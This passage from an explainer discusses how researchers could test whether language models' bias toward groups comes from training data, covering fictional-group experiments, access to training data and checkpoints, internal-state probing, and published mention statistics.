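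Nationalities and first names offer larger samples, but neighbouring countries often appear in the same news stories, so they are not fully independent. Inventing the groups may work better. *Rewriting History* cites experiments in which researchers trained models on fictional biographies to study how models learn facts. Researchers could likewise add text about 40 fictional peoples to the training data, randomly giving each one many or few mentions and a high or low share of hostile mentions. Random assignment would separate the effect of how often a group is mentioned from the effect of hostility, though fictional peoples would lack the history and indirect associations of real ones.

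### What outsiders can't test

Outsiders can equalise prompts and collect human labels for almost any model they can use. They can also compare the base model with the assistant if the developer releases the base model. Most of the other tests require access to the training data, including counting mentions after filtering, measuring the hostile share for each group, and matching training text to prompts. A public web corpus is an uncertain substitute because developers filter their training data.

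Retraining requires even more material. The method in *Rewriting History* requires saved copies of the partly trained model, the training documents in their original order, and the state of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the model's parameters). The finished model and a list of its data sources would not be enough.

Access to a model's internal states also helps, because its answers to users' questions may not reveal a difference between groups. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured how strongly the internal states of three open models represented a user as an expert. Mentioning the user's race or gender changed this measure, even though the reading level of the answers hardly changed. The same internal pattern also affected decisions in one small Gemma model, where strengthening or weakening it made the share of job applicants the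 model would hire range from 74.6% to 24.8%.

Developers could make some of these tests possible without releasing any text by publishing how often each group is mentioned and what share of those mentions are hostile. Meta published only word counts for Llama 2, so outsiders can't tell whether the model's higher toxicity rate for Mexicans reflects fewer mentions or a larger share of hostile ones.
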